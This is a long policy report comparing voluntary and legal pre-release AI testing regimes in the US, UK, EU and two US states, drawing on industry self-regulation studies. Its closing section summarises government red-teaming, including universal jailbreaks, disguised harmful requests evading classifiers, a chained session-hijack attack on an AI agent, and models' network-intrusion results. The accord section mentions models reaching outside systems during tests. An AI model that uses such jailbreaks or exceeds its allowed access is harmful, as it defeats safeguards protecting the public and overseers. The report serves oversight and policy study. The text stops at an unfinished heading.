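Open-weight models appear to be left out, although the order makes no exception for them. This is strange, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, which makes early warning especially useful. Part of the reason may be that the open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to submit them to the NSA for voluntary review.

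American developers of open-weight models can't tell whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review that may delay their larger competitors, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies working with open weights also don't know whether they could submit a model.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, rather than early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the product customers will use, but it leaves the company less time to fix a serious problem. The company could still add a filter or narrow the first release, but retraining the model would probably mean missing the launch date.

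The least certain term is the limit on staff access. Models would reportedly stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". The reports don't specify whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own, but it could also mean government employees handling the submitted copy. If Nolan is right, the framework restricts how a company uses its model internally before release, which the announced terms of the US centre's agreements do not. This would be a substantial concession, because AI companies use their newest models for their own research and programming.

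Various administration officials will reportedly run the review, with no single agency in charge, so a company may find it hard to know whose objection matters.

### When the government asks for a delay

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The best evidence comes from the weeks after Trump signed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said publicly that it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

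Neither case involved the finished framework, which did not exist until August. The export controls were imposed under separate powers, so the order's promise of no licensing did not prevent them. OpenAI agreed to the delay and, in its statement, described the request as part of continuing cooperation. Conner's inference that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind is plausible but hard to prove.

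The two cases show that to judge the consequences of refusing, a company has to consider what officials might do with their other powers as well as what the order says. The complaint crosses party lines, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He mainly wants Congress to set public rules for such interventions and let companies challenge them in court.

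### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted its two pages, one of which is signatures, on Truth Social (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft has a testing agreement with the US centre but did not sign the accord.

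The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models are then to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
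2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

None of the four layers involves sending a model to the government. The outside auditor also has a different job from a safety institute. An auditor might confirm that a company's monitoring catches every suspicious request about pathogens, while a safety institute might measure how much the model could help someone make one. Each could do its work and learn little about what the other checks.

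The accord applies earlier than a pre-deployment test, since its first layer applies during training. A model can do damage before it goes on sale, and the accord's passage about unintended hacking follows recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) described the same idea less warmly, as an instruction to companies to police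 themselves.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The task force had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the resulting deadlines:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
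|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Apply minimum internal standards to those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These deadlines are easy to check but require little. A company meets the second deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the audit itself has no deadline. The company may also have an auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit against. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the board meeting only as an aim.

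### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed a broader declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. It is called a declaration in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) and a call in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The Dutch government lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Early press reports gave different totals. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list.

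Developers promise to support evaluations of their models by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing arrangements. A company that already gives the British institute early access would not have to change anything, and neither would one that gives nobody early access, since it could say that doing so had not yet been appropriate.

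More ambitiously, the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming methods and stress-test results. Under the testing agreements, outsiders mostly learn what a government or company chooses to release. A shared format would let them compare models, though the signatories would still decide which findings were too sensitive to include.

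Developers also committed to having a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, which is a particular problem for open-weight models. The signatories plan to share information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for doing so would help.

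The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties. Its firmest language concerns strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in a country whose authorities have not yet set any.

### Britain's agreements

Britain's access to companies' models began with a political promise in June 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the country early or priority access for research and safety purposes. The AI Security Institute has since arranged its tests with individual companies, and the detailed terms of access are not public.

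The British government has published more general memoranda of understanding from 2025 with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They are not legally binding and cover security alongside other aims, such as using AI in public services. In December 2025, Google DeepMind also agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute under a research partnership.

Testers can get much deeper access than these general documents suggest. In September 2025 OpenAI said that British testers attacking its safeguards against biological misuse had received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. They could also read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger, which helped them see why an attack had worked.

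The institute reports its findings to the developer and keeps some details of its methods secret. It does not certify models as safe, and the developer decides whether to release them. The institute publishes some results, but not necessarily everything it finds.

Companies also made a newer set of promises in Britain, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among those that accepted the ten principles for responsible development, after a meeting with King Charles. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles, which are general pledges separate from the institute's arrangements for testing models.

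### What the law already requires

Some duties are mandatory, and the strictest are in the European Union. The AI Act imposes them on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These developers must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later.

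A code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they put the model on the European market. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

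Under the European system, companies can launch a model without waiting for official approval, but the Commission can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall it. None of the British or American testing arrangements includes this power.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than a set amount of computing power must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

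SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company promised in its framework to give the US centre every frontier model before release, it would be legally required to do so. This may discourage companies from making such specific promises.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety practices and gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Neither state has given itself the right to test a model before release.

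### The terms side by side

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Terms of the August framework are as reported in the press.

| Arrangement | Who may see the model | Who sees the results | Who can delay release | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre's testing agreements | The centre and evaluators from other agencies | The company and the agencies involved; the public sees what they choose to publish | The company | No penalty in the announced terms |
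| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | Federal reviewers, then jointly chosen partners | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Formally the company, though the government has asked for a delay | No penalty under the order; officials keep other powers, such as export controls |
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the company, as far as the audit requires | The company, its auditor and a board committee | The company | No legal penalty |
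| Paris Call | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | The public, for non-sensitive findings | The company | No penalty |
| UK agreements | The AI Security Institute | The institute and the company; the public sees selected findings | The company | No penalty; the institute cannot compel access |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The AI Office on formal request; outside evaluators under the code | The AI Office and the company | The company before launch; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
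| California's SB 53 | No state right of access | The public sees a report; the state receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The company | Fines of up to $1 million per violation of the publication and reporting duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No state right of access | The public sees safety practices; the state receives incident reports | The company | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of its duties and $3 million for later ones |

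## Why companies volunteer: economic theory and other industries

American and British companies can legally refuse government tests, yet most leading developers agree to them. Economists have studied similar choices by sellers who reveal the quality of their goods and by chemical companies that sign environmental codes. Companies may volunteer to show that their product is good, to prevent a new law, or to benefit from a programme's good reputation. The motive matters because it affects what a company does after joining. In the American chemical industry, companies that joined a voluntary safety programme cut their pollution no faster than those that stayed out.

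### Why silence can look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes. The merchant knows how many apples each box holds and may leave the label blank, but may not lie. Buyers who read "at least six apples" will assume there are exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have claimed seven. They will assume an unlabelled box is empty. The merchant therefore does best by revealing the true number, even without competitors.

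Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. If buyers can tell when he is holding something back, they assume the worst, so he reports everything. Milgrom thought the model could also describe a regulated company trying to persuade its regulator.

By this argument, the AI company with the safest model has a reason to prove it. Once it does, the next-safest company looks worse until it does the same, and so on. If the argument held completely, governments would need only a law against lying about safety. But it assumes that buyers can check a company's claims, that they know when it is withholding something, and that disclosure burdens a company very little. A government test, however, takes staff time, may delay a launch and exposes trade secrets to more people.

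### Five companies decide whether to take a test

Suppose five AI companies have models of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Customers pay an amount equal to the quality they expect. A test costs a company 0.8 and reveals its model's exact quality to everyone. Customers can't tell the untested models apart, so they value each one at the average quality of the untested group. In each round, a company takes the test if its model's quality minus the cost is higher than that average.

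| Cost of test | Round | Untested companies | Their average | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 would keep 4.2 and 4 would keep 3.2, so both take the test; 3 would keep only 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 would keep 2.2 and takes the test; 2 would keep only 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 would keep only 1.2, so nobody else takes the test |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 would keep 3.8 and takes the test; 4 would keep only 2.8 |
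| 1.2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 would keep 2.8 and takes the test; 3 would keep only 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 would keep only 1.8, so nobody else takes the test |

At a cost of 0.8, companies 5, 4 and 3 take part, and companies 2 and 1 stay out. At a cost of 1.2, only companies 5 and 4 take part.

If the untested companies have qualities from 1 to n, their average is (n + 1)/2. The best of them therefore raises its value by (n − 1)/2 when it takes the test, and it does so if that gain exceeds the cost. Company 3 gains 1, so it takes the test at a cost of 0.8 but not at 1.2. If the test were free, every company except the worst would take it, and customers would then know which one was the worst. If the test cost 2 or more, no company would take it.

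Customers also learn less from a company's refusal when the cost is higher. At a cost of 1.2, the companies that refuse include one of average quality. A safety institute that tests quickly and protects secrets well therefore attracts more companies and gives outsiders better reason to suspect those that still refuse.

### Why secret results weaken the incentive

Now suppose the test costs 0.8 again, but customers learn only which companies took it, not their results. Companies 5, 4 and 3 start out as the tested group. Customers value each at the group's average of 4, which leaves each company 3.2 after the cost.

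Company 2 now has a good reason to join. Customers value it at 1.5 while it is untested, but it would keep 2.7 if it joined, even though its arrival would lower the tested group's average to 3.5. Company 1 would then be the only untested company, with a value of 1. If it joined as well, the average would fall to 3 and it would keep 2.2.

All five companies have now taken the test, but customers know no more about their quality than they did at the start. The safest company keeps 2.2, compared with 4.2 when results were public. It stays only because customers would suspect a company that left. If customers instead valued an absent company at 3, every company would save 0.8 by leaving. If participation were also secret, taking the test would not improve a company's reputation.

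American and British testing is close to this case, because the public usually knows which companies cooperate but sees only some of the results. A company gets credit for taking part whatever the testers find. The theory therefore predicts that many companies will join but few will feel public pressure to do well. Companies still have private reasons to take part, such as getting expert help in finding flaws and earning the goodwill of officials.

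*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the same trade-off for outside reviews that developers host. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to host a review, but outsiders then can't judge its scope or quality, or press the developer to fix a serious problem. One compromise in the paper gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for sensitive details to be removed, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

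Milgrom also considered buyers who can absorb only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. An AI company that has run dozens of tests could likewise publish only its most favourable results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that leading companies rarely tested models both before and after adding safeguards, and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. Reporting results from only one of those stages can mislead readers.

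Customers can hold an undisclosed result against a company only if they know the result exists. Bowen and colleagues recommend requiring companies to tell approved government bodies what a model can do before and after safeguards are applied. That would solve the problem for officials, but the public would still depend on what officials chose to publish.

### Volunteering to head off a law

A company may also volunteer because it expects something worse if it refuses. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator that negotiates with a polluter while legislation is possible but uncertain. A journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, followed in 1998.

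Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 30 percent chance of passing. The expected cost of refusing to cooperate is then $30 million, so the company should accept any voluntary deal that costs less and removes the threat of the law. If the chance of passage falls to 5 percent, the company will spend at most $5 million on a deal. If the law would cost twice as much, these limits double.

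The regulator can also gain, because a voluntary deal gives the company more freedom to find cheap solutions. Segerson and Miceli found that when only one company is involved, some deal always benefits both sides. How much the company cleans up depends on how likely the law is. If the law is likely enough, the deal can achieve the best result for society, though it may not.

When several companies could head off a law by making concessions, each would like the others to make them. This free riding can prevent any agreement. But *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that part of an industry still has reason to volunteer when the whole industry faces a tax. Gaps in membership, such as the absence of Amazon and Meta from the US centre's testing agreements in May 2026, are therefore normal and don't prove free riding.

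The terms of AI testing fit this theory fairly well. Companies have conceded early access, which burdens them relatively little, but kept control of the release date, which could matter a great deal in a race with competitors. If the theory is right, they would concede more if Congress came close to passing a licensing law, and less if that prospect faded.

In the United States, however, the threat comes from executive power as well as legislation. Export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are much harder to predict than a bill in Congress.

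A voluntary programme can also mean that the government has no credible threat. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that such programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out environmental taxes. The existence of an agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much pressure companies are under, and what they give up under it is better evidence.

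### Sharing a good name

Companies in the same industry also share a reputation. Lenox (2004) pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that a failure to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry. A disaster at one AI company could lead to distrust and new rules for all of them.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), treat voluntary programmes as clubs that distinguish members from non-members. Members pay to meet the club's standards, and in return only they can use its name. One member's use of the name doesn't stop another from using it. If members do things they would not have done alone, the public also benefits, for example from cleaner air.

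Such a club has to attract members and then make sure they keep to the standards. If joining is too burdensome, few companies will join. If nobody checks on members, some will benefit from the club's reputation without meeting its standards, and that reputation will eventually lose its value. Potoski and Prakash consider outside audits important for this reason. A club can also become too popular, because membership no longer sets a company apart once all its competitors have joined.

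The NIST consortium offers little of this kind of benefit, because it has hundreds of members and limits what they may say about their membership. A testing agreement distinguishes a company more, because few companies have one, but it doesn't show that the company's models are safe.

### Responsible Care: a club without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. The 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that the public blamed the industry as a whole. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices. The practices specified what systems companies should have, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and assessed its own progress. By 2000 the association had not expelled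 any member for failing to comply.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong, as the idea of a shared reputation would suggest, but so were firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or facilities, so it is safer to conclude only that the programme did not speed up improvement.

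The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Only the comparison with non-members shows why a trade association would have been wrong to cite that figure as proof of success.

Later studies found that the programme had mixed effects. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that the programme raised the toxicity-weighted pollution of members' plants by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that it reduced accidents. Their main estimate was 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. Another method gave only 0.66 fewer, so the size of the reduction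 is less certain than its direction.

One possible explanation is that an accident damages the company's own plant and workers, while routine pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, AI companies that volunteer will put more work into problems that hurt them directly, such as model theft, than into dangers to people who aren't their customers.

The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, which should have helped if the problem was a lack of checks. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

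The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6 percent since 2017. Crediting the programme with that decline requires a comparison with non-members, as it does for the emissions cuts of the 1990s.

The White House Accord is the AI arrangement that most resembles Responsible Care, because it prescribes controls and audits without setting a maximum level of risk for models. The chemical industry's experience suggests that companies can adopt such controls and audits without making their products safer. It also suggests that membership is a poor guide to quality, since the companies with the most to hide may be keen to join.

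### ISO 14001: a club with audits

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, launched in 1996. A plant that wants certification must review its environmental practices, make a plan to improve them and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Setting up such a system and having outsiders audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Plants need yearly audits to renew the certificate, but they don't have to show that they have cut pollution.

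Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air-pollution law, of which 151 had certificates by December 2001. They measured how long each facility was in violation of the rules during 2000 and 2001. Because facilities that seek certification may differ from others, they first modelled which ones became certified, then estimated the effect of certification while controlling for earlier violations, inspections and other factors.

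Potoski and Prakash concluded that certification reduced time out of compliance by about 7 percent of the year, or 25 days. Without these adjustments, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the correction for which plants join. The researchers got similar results with several other statistical models, but they acknowledge the limits of a study that could not assign plants to the programme at random.

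Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), extended the finding to pollution, reporting that members of ISO 14001 on average polluted less as well as complying better.

ISO 14001 is a reason to expect more from a voluntary AI testing programme that includes regular outside checks. But the plants were already subject to binding pollution rules, and plants that government inspectors visited more often were more likely to join. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that voluntary standards can replace mandatory ones, or that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. An AI company in Europe has binding safety duties that an audit could help it meet. In the United States, federal law sets no comparable duties for frontier models, so an auditor would mostly check the company against its own promises.

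The disappointing results of certification under Responsible Care also suggest that audits don't always make a voluntary programme effective. It is hard to say why one of the two programmes apparently worked and the other didn't, because they differed in many ways and the studies measured different things.

### INPO: peer review beside a regulator

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. It reviews its members' plants with help from other operators' staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, licenses the same plants and can shut them down.

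King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had twice chosen to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. Members therefore knew that ignoring their peers could have serious consequences.

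This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the chemical industry because it comes from a close study of one institution. All American nuclear operators belonged to INPO, so researchers had no non-members to compare them with and can't easily separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

The arrangement still makes sense because engineers from another plant know where to look for problems, and a company may be franker with them than with an inspector. The regulator makes it risky to ignore what they find. The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members exchange information privately, has some of INPO's advantage in expertise and frankness. But no American agency licenses frontier models, so the Forum has no equivalent of the NRC to back it up. The European AI Office comes closer to the NRC's role because it has legal powers.

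A self-regulatory organisation for AI, which the White House has considered, would have the same weakness as the Forum unless it could punish its members or refer them to an agency that could. According to Andrew King's article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, more effective programmes share outside pressure to discipline members, clear and impartial checks, and a way to write new rules as circumstances change.

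### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fewer than ten companies build the leading American AI models, whereas Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, had 160 member firms by 1996. AI is more like nuclear power in this respect, because a small group of companies can watch one another closely and notice if one drops out. But members of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organization, faced limited competition because the government regulated their markets, while AI companies compete fiercely. The small number of companies also makes the effect of voluntary testing hard to measure. Researchers can't repeat the studies of chemical firms with half a dozen AI companies, most of which have joined.

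**Fast releases.** A chemical plant runs for decades, so a yearly audit can catch a problem while there is still time to fix it, but an AI company may release several models in a year. Each test can delay a product that a rival is about to match, which raises the cost of taking part, much as in the example with five companies. The 30 days of access in the White House scheme could matter little to a company with time to spare and a great deal to one in a close race. Legislation is also slow, so a company may think it can release several more models before any new law takes effect.

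American law made plants report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, which let King and Lenox show that the program was disappointing. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". In AI, a safety institute may know that a model is dangerous but can't punish the company, and the customers who could punish it by leaving don't know about the problem.

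**Harm to outsiders.** In Grossman's example, buyers pay more for a full box of apples because they will eat them. Most of the people killed in an AI-assisted biological attack would not be customers who chose the model. Some customers may even prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and a published finding that a model is unusually good at hacking could attract customers.

Grossman's remedy for sellers who can't prove their quality was a warranty. A carmaker can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will distrust one that offers less than full cover. But a warranty protects the buyer, not other people who may be harmed, and an AI company could not credibly promise to compensate the victims of a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Market pressure therefore gives companies only a weak reason to submit to demanding tests for the most serious dangers, and governments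 have to rely more on the threat of regulation.

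## What national tests before release have found

Government testers have found faults in AI products that the companies then fixed, in one case within a day. Their published results also show that in about two years the best models went from struggling with beginners' hacking exercises to taking over a simulated company network. But the British and American institutes publish only some of their tests, and one of their most serious findings of 2026 came from an accident.

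### The first joint tests, in late 2024

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart published their joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and their test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

American and British testers examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In the American tests, it solved 32.5 percent of 40 public hacking puzzles, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The British testers used 47 puzzles, most of them their own. At apprentice level, the upgraded model solved 36 percent and the next best solved 29 percent. The upgraded model was therefore about as good at hacking as models already on sale, though its rank differed between the two sets of puzzles.

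Both teams also got past the safeguards most of the time, partly with jailbreaks that were already public. Anthropic had released the model in October, four weeks before the public could read these findings.

The two institutes tested o1 on biology, hacking and software development. The model solved 45 percent of the 40 hacking puzzles in the American tests, including three in cryptography that no comparison model had solved. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, which would have made o1 look weaker than it was, so the American testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors.

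The institutes called both sets of results preliminary, because they had limited time and resources. They did not recommend for or against release.

### Flaws found and fixed in 2025

In 2025 the two institutes also attacked products and safeguards to find faults the companies could fix. OpenAI and Anthropic described the results that September.

The US centre found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser and carry out tasks for its user. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and act as the user on other websites. The centre's engineers first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. The engineers then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. Testers who examined only the software or only the model would probably have missed it. OpenAI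 said it fixed the problem within one business day.

British testers focused on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining its classifiers, the filters that check conversations for dangerous content.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers. The testers found several ways to disguise a harmful request, as well as a universal jailbreak, which works for many different requests. Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough and redesigned that part of the system.

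These accounts come mainly from companies that want to show that voluntary testing works, and outsiders can't see whether all the reported flaws were fixed. The repairs also did not make the safeguards secure. The AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 that it could automatically produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that earlier attacks on 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29, a rate that would not stop a patient attacker.

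### Hacking tests in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. AISI tested it on capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. AISI also tested it in a cyber range, where the model has to get through a simulated network and each step depends on the ones before.

Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level cybersecurity puzzles, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

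The table gives the published results for this range. In each attempt, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

| Model | Published | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 |
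| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, Chinese) | July 2026 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The simulated network has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access to the network. The model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

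OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, while the older GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were near 50 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview means little, because AISI's whole suite has 95 tasks across four levels and the lead is probably worth about one task. Mythos Preview's own score also differs by more than 2.8 points between AISI's two accounts.

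GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete "The Last Ones". AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a company can't avoid building a model that can hack well just by not training it to hack, and governments have reason to test every leading model.

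In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, and six with about 26 to 88 percent, so part of the improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. Completing the "Cooling Tower" range for the first time is better evidence of progress.

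In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, and later models did better than that trend predicted.

Much less is public about test results in biology and chemistry. In its first trends report, in December 2025, AISI said that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of both subjects, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). That finding covers more than 30 models together, so it doesn't show which one is the most dangerous.

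### Nineteen actions against real people

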